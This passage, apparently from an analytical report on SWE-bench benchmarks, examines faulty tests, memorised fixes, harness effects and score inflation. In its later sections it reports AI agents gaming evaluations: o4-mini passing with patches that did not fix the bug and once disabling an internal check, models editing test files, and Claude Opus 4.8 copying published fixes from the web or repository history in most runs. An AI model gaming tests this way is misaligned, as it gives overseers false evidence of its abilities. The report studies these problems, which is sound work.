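| Noise ceiling on 731 tasks | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The two reviews' totals differ by 49 tasks, but their counts of tasks that reject correct work differ by only about 10. Most of the difference comes from lenient tests, which are harder to spot because nothing visibly fails.

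The record score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, 26 to 36 more than these ceilings allow. A system that solved every sound task would need to pass only 15% to 20% of the unfair ones to reach 587, a smaller share than GPT-5.2 passed of the unfair tasks in Verified. A system that solved 90% of the sound tasks would have to pass about half of the unfair ones. As many as 69 of the 587 passes, or 9 points of the score, could also be incomplete fixes that lenient tests failed to catch.

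These figures depend on the first filter, since neither review covered the 445 tasks it passed. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges read all 731 tasks and flagged 258 (35%) for overly strict tests alone. That count may be too high, because the researchers had no Pro tasks known to be sound that they could use to check how often the judges were wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) needed reliable tests for a different purpose and selected tasks using a language model and some human review. It found that 270 of the 731 did not meet its standard, though a task can miss that standard without being unfair, for example if its tests are weak. All these checks point to a substantial problem, but none gives a precise ceiling.

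### Datacurve's regrading

Datacurve, which had built a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked Pro by regrading models' solutions. According to its website, Pro's tests produced 8% false positives (wrong solutions that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that failed). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that the company had drawn 30 Pro tasks at random and had 10 model configurations attempt each task three times, which would be about 900 attempts. A language model judged the results.

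If the 25% is the share of all correct solutions that failed, a system that was always right would score about 75% on Pro. Datacurve reached this figure about six weeks before OpenAI's audit arrived at a very close ceiling by a different method. Part of the agreement is luck, because all 900 attempts were on the same 30 tasks and a few unusual tasks could move the figure a long way. With so few tasks, a measured rate of 25% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

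Datacurve also had a reason to find faults, since it was promoting a replacement. Its website describes Pro's tasks as single-file changes, although Deng and colleagues report that they change four files on average. The regrading is useful as a second opinion, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers had found many lenient tests in Verified before OpenAI's audit. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write more tests, then looked for patches that had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers examined each difference to decide whether the original tests were at fault.

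In one example, the task was to make a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn handle missing values. The original test removed the x and y values of the same points, so it didn't cover points with only one value missing. A patch by an IBM agent passed that test but raised an error when only an x value was missing.

The researchers found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them were wrong. The software that reads the test results also sometimes misread a comment as the name of a test. Fixing this bug exposed 79 wrong patches, two of which were already among the 92. The total was 169 wrong patches on Verified, or 345 including a smaller edition of the benchmark.

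Scores changed only modestly. The leading agent fell from 55% to 53.6% and tied with the one that had been second. But the method could only be used on tasks that at least one agent had solved, and it found only the faults that GPT-4o's tests exposed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found far more with a more aggressive approach in *SWE-ABS*. They had language models write plausible but wrong patches, then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed Verified's own tests, about one in five. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

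That reduction is probably too large, because new tests can be too strict as well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the developers' particular fix. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one Django task, the program passes a database password to another program, and the new test uses a password stored as a number instead of text. Yu and colleagues count 25 patches as wrong because they don't convert the number to text. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could equally call the conversion an unstated requirement of the kind OpenAI objected to.

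Earlier studies found fewer wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on Verified were wrong. All these studies used older systems, so the figure for current models could be lower or higher.

Errors in the two directions partly cancel out in the total score. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the top 30 systems by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests raised the scores of a top 30 by about 9 points at the median. Both figures are probably overestimates. The errors distort the ranking more than the total, because systems differ in how much they gain from lenient tests and lose from strict ones. All 30 systems changed rank in the first study, and 28 did in the second.

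### OpenAI as auditor

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the Pro audit in the same week as its GPT-5.6 Sol model. If Wombatech is right about the 80.3%, a rival held the record at the time. OpenAI also chose which tasks to examine, using its own model in the first audit and its own automated filter in the second.

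However, both audits embarrassed OpenAI, which had created Verified and had recommended Pro only five months before retracting the advice. Outside researchers have found the same kinds of faults in both benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models independently, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. There is little reason to doubt that many of the tasks are faulty, but the exact numbers are harder to trust because outsiders can't check them.

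Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its findings on Pro without saying which tasks it considered broken. Researchers who wanted a cleaner version of Pro have had to use other evidence. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a 618-task set made by removing only the 113 tasks with publicly documented faults. Of those 113, 112 were identified in another public audit and one in OpenAI's.

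Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what they did to prevent leaks. Anyone publishing a score would also have to give a separate one for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, such as the one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks.

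For Verified, the second score would be the most useful part. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks, anyone could work out how Claude Opus 5 did on the other 418 and how many of the 82 it passed. Publishing more than that carries some risk, because a full account of what the hidden tests require would give future models the information they need to pass unfair tasks. A list of task numbers would avoid most of that risk.

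## Have the models seen the answers? Tests for memorised solutions

Models have certainly been trained on many of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified, and this contamination probably helps explain scores above 83.6%. It is much harder to tell how many points it adds, because a model that has memorised a fix might have been able to produce it anyway.

### How a fix gets into the training data

When AI developers collect public code for training, they usually take recent copies of each repository so that models learn current functions. A recent copy of Django contains every past bug fix that later changes haven't removed. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) examined The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, which ends in September 2023. The collection includes all 12 repositories used in Verified and 78.9% of the fixes. Most companies don't disclose their training data,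 but most of the fixes date from before 2023, and nearly all leading models since GPT-4 have training data that runs to 2024 or later.

The same information also appears in release notes, in discussions under the issues and in copies of the benchmark itself. A model may have picked up more or less of it:

| What the model knows | Example from django-11099 |
|---|---|
| The repository | Django keeps its username checks in a file called `validators.py` |
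| The later code | In newer versions, the pattern for usernames ends in `\Z` |
| The issue | Someone complained that usernames could end in a newline and suggested a new pattern |
| The gold patch | The developers replaced `$` with `\Z` in two lines and kept `^` |

Familiarity with the repository is an advantage any experienced Django developer has, and few people would call it cheating. A model that has memorised the later code can compare it with the old code it is given, which can help almost as much as having memorised the patch. Having memorised the issue matters less, since the model receives the text anyway.

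Solutions in the issue text are a separate problem from memorisation, because any model can read them, whatever its training. The SWE-bench+ study by Aleithan and colleagues, cited in Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that the issue or its comments gave away the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. This makes memorisation harder to test for, because a model can appear to remember a fix it has just read.

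Developers can try to keep benchmarks out of their training data, a process called decontamination. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on it. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and filtering out files that contain "canary strings", unique phrases that mark them as test material. These measures can remove copies of SWE-bench, but the fixes would remain in the training data unless the developer also left out Django and the other projects that its tasks come from.

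### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns per task, and could change its questions in response to the replies and write the first words of a model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

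OpenAI published one example of what it calls strong contamination from each model. They are not equally convincing.

Given only the identifier django-11099 and asked for the task and the patch, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both changed lines with the correct line numbers. Its pattern kept `^`, as the developers' fix did, although the pattern suggested in the issue used `\A`. It also misquoted the issue, presenting the developers' version as the suggested one. This is good evidence that the model had learned the fix and was not just solving a problem it remembered.

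In django-11451, Django's login code queries the database even when there is no username. Given the task number and part of the description, GPT-5.2 produced the condition the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 output the exact gold patch, but the model put the new lines in the wrong place. Some websites use another field, such as an email address, as the username. The developers' code looks for that field before checking whether the username is missing, while GPT-5.2's version checks first, so it would reject everyone who logged in that way. The model had described its patch as approximate, and it might well have put the lines in the right place if it had been able to see the file.

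For astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted almost perfectly a comment and four lines of code that the developers' fix had deleted. The model could have learned those lines from any copy of astropy made before the fix, and GPT-5's question had already revealed what the fix was about. The example shows that the model had memorised details of the repository, but it's weak evidence that it had memorised the solution.

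OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the models remembered. Its method is also better at showing what persistent questioning can extract from a model than what the model would recall while fixing a bug. The same method found fewer and milder cases of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how common recall is. Human experts divided each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and revealed them to the models one at a time. After each piece, they checked whether the model's answer contained task details it hadn't been given. Every model showed clear evidence of exposure in more than 65% of the tasks and recalled specific parts of the patch or tests in more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer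 could often guess from part of the issue. The 18% is stronger evidence of recall, although a model could also guess a short fix.

To test whether a model would give the same solution every time, Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine tasks, five times each, in separate conversations. In the main test, the model saw the issue but not the repository. For django-11451 and django-11099, it wrote the same patch all five times, in under six seconds and without any analysis, and the patches passed the tests. For astropy-13236, the patches varied and the model began by analysing the problem, which fits the doubts about OpenAI's example.

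Song concludes that models either recall a fix perfectly or not at all, but nine tasks are far too few to establish this. The two Django fixes are only a couple of lines long, and the issue for django-11099 suggests a solution, so a model that worked them out rather than recalling them might also answer quickly and the same way each time. The test would be more informative if it included equally simple tasks that were too new for the model to have seen.

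### Familiar names and file paths

Some experiments measure how well models know the repositories rather than the fixes. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked models to name the file containing a bug without showing them how the repository was organised. According to Song, the models named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from other repositories.

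The gap suggests that models have learned these repositories unusually well. It doesn't show that they have memorised the answers, because someone familiar with Django could guess that a bug in username checks is in `validators.py`. One correct guess is usually enough, because more than 80% of the fixes in Verified change a single file, according to earlier work cited in *RepoMirage* (2026). *RepoMirage* also reports that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. That could be because the model had learned where to look, or because the issues made the location obvious.

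Chen and colleagues tested how much models depend on this familiarity by disguising the code. They reworded the issues and renamed the repository's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the functions in the relevant files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same. All four models did worse:

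| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's result comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of exposure, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

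The disguise might make the code harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were created after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The equal scores suggest that the disguise didn't make the code harder to understand, but the test was small. On Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, and luck could hide a change of that size.

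The number of actions the model took is more informative, because it doesn't depend on a handful of passes. With the disguise, GPT-5.4 mini took 76% more actions on Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. Most of the extra actions on Verified went into exploring the code. This suggests the model normally saves a lot of effort because it already knows the old repositories.

That knowledge doesn't always decide whether a model succeeds. In django-11999, one agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, but submitted the same patch both times. The drop of 6 to 14 points probably overstates how much models gain from remembering fixes, because it also reflects their knowledge of the repositories and, perhaps, the difficulty of working with confusing names.

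### Comparing patches with the developers' fixes

The most obvious test is whether a model's patch matches the gold patch. Wu and colleagues explain why this can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model can arrive at the same fix by reasoning, especially if the issue suggests it, and a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can write it in different code. An agent may also have found the fix online during the run. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that this happened on SWE-bench Pro.

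*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to Scale AI's newer benchmark of the same name. In some of its tasks, agents must reorganise code as developers had done in real pull requests. For the patches that passed, the researchers measured overlap with the gold patch by dividing the number of added lines found in both patches by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. When agents had to write new tests, the averages were only 0.08 to 0.11.

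The first two figures imply that the agents shared more of their added lines with the developers than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer. If two patches are equally long and share a fraction f of their lines, this measure equals f/(2 − f), so a value of 0.51 means they share about 68% of their lines, and 0.35 means about 52%. This overlap doesn't prove that the agents remembered the solutions, because reorganising code involves moving existing lines and many of the tasks specify how the result should be structured. The averages also make it unlikely that the agents were routinely copying whole patches from memory.

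Anthropic screens its models' results for signs of memorisation. In a footnote to the announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, the company says that it flagged some tasks in its SWE-bench evaluations and that the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. Raghavendra and colleagues say that Anthropic excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores, but this isn't in the quoted footnote. According to the blog post, the score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro still includes them. The post also criticises Anthropic for not identifying the flagged tasks or giving a score without them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5, which scored 58.6%, would remain if both models were screened the same way.

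Anthropic gave more detail for Claude Mythos Preview, according to an unofficial summary of the system card. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, looking for distinctive code and comments that a competent programmer would be unlikely to write independently. Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if it flagged the task for any model. At its standard threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, that would leave at least 9.6 points of a 13.1-point lead.

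This is useful evidence that the newer model's lead did not come mainly from copied text. But comparing two models gives little indication of how much memorisation raised both scores. The screen can also miss a model that has memorised one crucial detail, such as the name of a setting, and writes the rest itself.

### Removing the tasks that models could have seen

BenchChecker, a method by Wu and colleagues, looks for contamination without judging patches. It first tests whether a model was trained on a repository by giving it the beginnings of code snippets that recur there and checking whether it can supply an unusual word that comes next. If the model succeeds more often than expected by chance, the repository was probably in its training data. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the repository when the model's training data ended. If so, it marks the task as contaminated.

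On three open models whose training data is public, the method identified 98% of the contaminated tasks in Verified and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. When the researchers applied it to commercial models, every repository appeared to be in the training data, so in practice the remaining tasks were those whose fixes developers had later removed or rewritten.

Wu and colleagues recalculated the scores of the ten best systems on the public leaderboard using only these tasks. Scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values, or about 4 to 8 percentage points.

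Some of the drop has nothing to do with memory, because the remaining tasks are harder. About 14% of them had an estimated time of one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Each system's success rates on short and long tasks can be used to estimate how much its score would fall from this change alone:

| System | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Drop in points | Drop expected from harder tasks |
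|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 8.3 | 3.1 |

This adjustment leaves about 2 to 5 points unexplained for each of the ten systems. That range is uncertain because only 149 or 174 tasks are left, depending on the model, and a model's score on a random selection of that size would often differ from its score on the full set by 2 or 3 points. Code that developers later rewrote may also be harder to fix in ways the time estimates don't capture. On the other hand, models could still have learned about the fixes for the remaining tasks from release notes, discussions or older copies of the code.

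Scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by 20% or more for all ten systems. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on memory when bugs are hard to fix. But the best system solved 19 of the 42 tasks in this group and 9 of the 25 that remained. Solving two more of those 25 would have almost eliminated its drop.

The same caution applies to results on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark for several programming languages. Wu and colleagues used its 128 Java tasks and found that the score of one system, which used Llama 4, fell by 55.9%. But that system had solved only 20 tasks to begin with, so its score fell by 8.7 percentage points, from 15.6% to 6.9%, which is close to the largest drop on Verified.

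Newer models' scores fell less when the researchers removed contaminated tasks. On Verified, GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 42.5% of its score (9.5 points), while the best system of 2025 lost 5.2% (4.1 points). One would expect this if newer models could solve more of the tasks without having seen the fixes.

Having seen a fix was also neither necessary nor sufficient for success. All ten systems solved 61 tasks whose fixes were no longer in the code, although 21 of these tasks had hints in the issue. All ten failed 30 tasks whose fixes were still in the code, and in 16 of these they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

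### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a fix written after its training ended. Jimenez and colleagues therefore compared results on older and newer tasks in their first experiments. Most models did about equally well on both, which suggested that they weren't just reproducing later versions of the code. But the best model solved only about 2% of the tasks, so there were few successes to compare. Current models can also memorise much more.

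SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live apply the idea continuously by adding recent issues as developers resolve them. Chen and colleagues' 110 newer tasks came from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench. GPT-5.4 mini scored 17.27% on them, far below its 46.8% on Verified with the same simple harness.

The 29.5-point gap can't all be attributed to contamination, because the newer tasks come from a different collection and may be harder or have worse descriptions. Disguising Verified's code lowered the model's score to 35.6%, which is still twice its score on the newer tasks. Unless the model could still rely heavily on memorised solutions after the disguise, most of the gap must come from differences between the tasks. The 17.27% score on the newer tasks also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, because there are only 110 of them.

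A better comparison would use old and new issues from the same projects, matched for difficulty and quality. Researchers would have to repeat it regularly, because a task that is new to one model may be in the next model's training data.

### How many points memory adds

Memory raises a score only when a model passes a task it would otherwise have failed. Django-11099 is an easy task with a suggested solution in the issue, so a strong model would probably pass whether or not it remembered the fix. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could recite the patch, which shows it had seen the patch before, but remembering it may not have raised the model's score.

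By contrast, memory probably turned a failure into a pass in django-14725, where GPT-5.2 recalled the setting `edit_only`, which the task did not mention. It also wrote that its copy of the code might predate the setting and that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

The difference can be put into a simple formula. If a model remembers the fixes for a share r of the tasks and would have solved a share s of those tasks anyway, memory adds at most

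r × (1 − s)

to its score. Suppose r is 18%, in line with Chen and colleagues' figure for specific recall. A model that would have solved half of the remembered tasks gains up to 9 points, while one that would have solved 80% gains up to 3.6. The actual gain may be smaller, since short and simple fixes are probably the easiest to remember as well as the easiest to work out.

These figures fit reasonably well with the 2 to 5 points left over from Wu and colleagues' results. The effect is most plausibly a few points for the best systems of 2025, but it could approach 10 points for weaker models, or if one also counts the advantage of knowing the repositories.

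An effect of this size can't explain most of the rise in scores. GPT-4o, which scored 33.2% on Verified in August 2024, was also trained after developers had published most of the fixes. Later models may have memorised more of them because they are larger and because people have written so much about the benchmark. But the leading systems lost little when Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks, so extra memorisation is unlikely to account for a rise of more than 40 points by early 2026.

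This estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure during training. OpenAI gives examples of exposure but doesn't estimate how it changed over time, while Wu and colleagues found that its effect was shrinking. But the newest systems they tested date from 2025 and scored below 80%.

OpenAI's argument is stronger for scores near the maximum. Once a model can solve nearly all the fair tasks, most of the points left to gain come from tasks with flawed tests, where s is low and one remembered detail can decide the result. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed account for 6.2 points of its score, and the 67 or more faulty tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed account for at least 13.4 points. All of these points could come from memory, though good guesses or an over-strict audit may explain some of them. Even so, a few points is a reasonable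 estimate of the effect of memory at a score of 75%, but it may be far too low at 97%.

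## The same model in a different test set-up

What a model memorised in training stays the same from test to test, but the harness depends on the evaluator. Changing only the harness can move a model's score on the same tasks by more than ten points. Some harnesses have also let models find the published fix during the run, which makes part of the recent progress on these benchmarks look larger than it was.

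### What evaluators can change

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests |
| Tools | A command line alone, or special tools for viewing and editing files as well |
| Number of attempts | One patch, or several candidates from which the harness picks one |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.8 scores 79.5% at low effort and 91.2% at maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual |
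| Budget | Scale AI raised the limit on SWE Atlas from 250 steps to 500 for newer models |
| Tasks left out | Developers have reported scores on 477, 489 or all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified |
| Network access | Epoch AI blocks it, while other evaluators have allowed it so that agents can install software |

The instruction about tests can decide whether a good patch passes. Epoch AI explains on its SWE-bench Verified page that without it, a model might rename a function while tidying the code. That could be a sensible change in a real project, where the developer would update the tests to match. But the benchmark grades the patch with the project's own tests, which still use the old name, so the patch can fail.

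Leaving out a few tasks usually changes a score very little, but tight limits on text and time can change it a lot. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long series of commands and outputs can fill it. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds for each of 169 tasks from Verified. The model solved 43 tasks when the harness supplied the whole conversation in order, and 72 when the harness shortened older outputs and intervened whenever the model stalled or repeated itself. Three other models also improved. Some current models have windows of a million tokens, so this gain of 17 percentage points probably overstates the effect in an ordinary test.

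*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites an analysis of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21. Even with the same model and harness, pass rates changed with the random seed and with how AI21 allocated the containers, the isolated environments in which agents work.

### How many points a harness is worth

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder reports that the two models scored between about 55% and 72% across three harnesses. Epoch AI considers the harness the largest single influence on agentic test scores, especially for weaker models.

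For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran three OpenAI models on the benchmark in two harnesses. Terminus-2 provides only a command line, and Codex is OpenAI's own coding product. The companies Scale AI and Reflection AI ran a similar test on a repaired edition of the benchmark with 642 tasks, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). The table shows some of these results with two older ones.

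| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verified | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | 4.2 | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pro | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex) | 12.4 | CAIS |
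| GPT-5.4 nano | Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | 14.7 | CAIS |
| Inkling | Pro V2 | 84.1% (Pi) | 91.6% (OpenCode) | 7.5 | Dan and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | Pro V2 | 96.0% (Pi) | 97.7% (OpenCode) | 1.7 | Dan and colleagues |

A low score in this table can have little to do with programming. When Brand and Denain ran SWE-bench Verified, some models often failed to call the tools they had, and each such run counted as a failure. Developers also train models to work with particular tools, so a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones.

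The choice of harness can reverse the ranking of two models. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on Pro, 6.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4. In the developers' reported scores, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. The harness also affects the measured gap between a larger and a smaller model. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4 nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex.

The right harness depends on the purpose. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness to compare models and a leading product, such as Codex or Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. A standard harness is the same for every model but may suit some better than others. A harness tuned for each model avoids that problem, but its developer may have tuned it to the benchmark.

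The effect looks much smaller for the strongest recent models. On Pro V2, the best and worst of three harnesses were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, partly because models scoring above 95% have little room to improve. Kimi K3 still failed about 1.7 times as many tasks in its worst harness as in its best, but the difference was only 11 tasks.

Some of these differences are also due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that most comparisons rely on single runs, so nobody knows whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same test. For two runs of 731 tasks with scores near 50%, the standard error of the gap is at most about 2.6 points. Chance could therefore account for much of GPT-5.4's 4.2-point gap, but not for the 12- to 15-point gaps of its smaller versions.

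A poor connection to the benchmark can also make a harness look worse than it is. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a test in which the scores of five harnesses using the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

A harness that uses more computing power doesn't always get better results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The model scored 57.8% in a harness that used 3.9 million input tokens, and 52.1% in one that used 256.9 million.

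### Epoch AI's upgrade in February 2026

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI changed the harness, token limits and agent environments in its set-up for SWE-bench Verified. It then tested its most important models again. Their scores improved "significantly", according to the changelog, which doesn't give the size of the gains or separate the effects of the three changes.

Epoch AI measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 in June 2025 with its earlier tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. This shortfall was one of the more extreme cases, so it is a poor guide to the average gain.

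In the new set-up, the model has a command line and two file-editing tools modelled on those of Anthropic and OpenAI. After each turn, it receives a reminder of how many tokens it has left. Each task has a limit of 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text that the model has already processed. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop.

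Plotting Epoch AI's old and new scores as one series would show a jump in February 2026 that no new model caused. Epoch AI therefore leaves the older results out of its default chart.

### When the fix is within reach

Whether an agent can look up the published fix also depends on the harness. Unlike memorisation, looking up the fix leaves a record, because the run's transcript includes the agent's actions.

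The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for cases like this. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people checked each successful case. For SWE-bench Verified, the logs covered 2,490 runs, with five models each attempting 498 tasks once. The models had internet access so that they could install other software.

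OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after reading a later version of the code. CAISI found no case where GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek R1-0528 successfully looked up a fix. Claude Opus 4 saw some later changes in the repositories' histories, but never the fix for the task it was working on. In five other runs, o4-mini passed the tests with a patch that clearly didn't solve the problem. In one case, the bug set off an internal check in the program, which o4-mini disabled.

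These cases amount to 0.1% and 0.2% of the runs. Hamin and Edelman present both figures as lower bounds in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, since the search may have missed some cases. Failed attempts were more common. For example, models sometimes changed the test files, but the grader restores those files before running them.

SWE-bench users had also discovered in 2025 that some task environments contained later history. The maintainers had tried to remove it, but their code had missed some of it. They repaired the environments and, according to Jain, did more clean-up in early 2026. They believed that lookups had affected only a small fraction of runs, although they had no automatic way to check the old transcripts. CAISI's numbers fit that view. SWE-bench Pro also contained later history.

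### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

Lookup was far more common when the company Cursor tested a newer model in 2026. Cursor sells a code editor with AI features and its own coding model, Composer. According to Jain's write-up of the study, Cursor had an AI agent read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The agent judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix, without being told whether the model's patch had passed.

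In 57% of the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's later history. Of its successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

Cursor then removed the later history, blocked most network access and ran the tasks again. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 percentage point.

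Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks with open access, roughly 400 of them (63%) with a retrieved fix. With access closed, it solved only about 103 fewer, so it could apparently have solved around three quarters of those 400 without help. As with memorised fixes, retrieving a fix raises a score only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed.

Dan and colleagues found a similar result with a model they do not name. It had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about two thirds. The other 114 tasks are 15.6% of the benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Claude Opus 4.8 lost. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repaired version of Pro, in which blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, a difference far too large to be chance.

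There is reason for some caution about Cursor's exact numbers. Cursor competes with the developers of the models it tested, and it prefers its own private benchmark, so it gains if people trust public ones less. But its own model had the largest drop on Pro, which makes deliberate bias less likely. Some of Cursor's environments also predated the SWE-bench maintainers' repair. Newer copies would give agents less history to search, but the repair didn't stop them from finding fixes on the web.

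Models also tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor prompted them to keep working without stopping. The 63% figure therefore applies to one model, prompt and harness, and could be much lower with others. In one test of the later Claude Opus 5, Dan and colleagues left the network open, and the model contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs.

### How lookup changes the trend

Lookup affected the trend because it raised newer Claude models' scores much more than older ones'. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers other programming languages, show this most clearly. All three models in the table ran at maximum effort.

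| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.13 |
| Gain from 4.6 to 4.8 | 14.83 | 5.97 | 8.86 |

From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the score rises by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points with restricted access. Restricting access therefore removes about 60% of the apparent progress (8.86/14.83).

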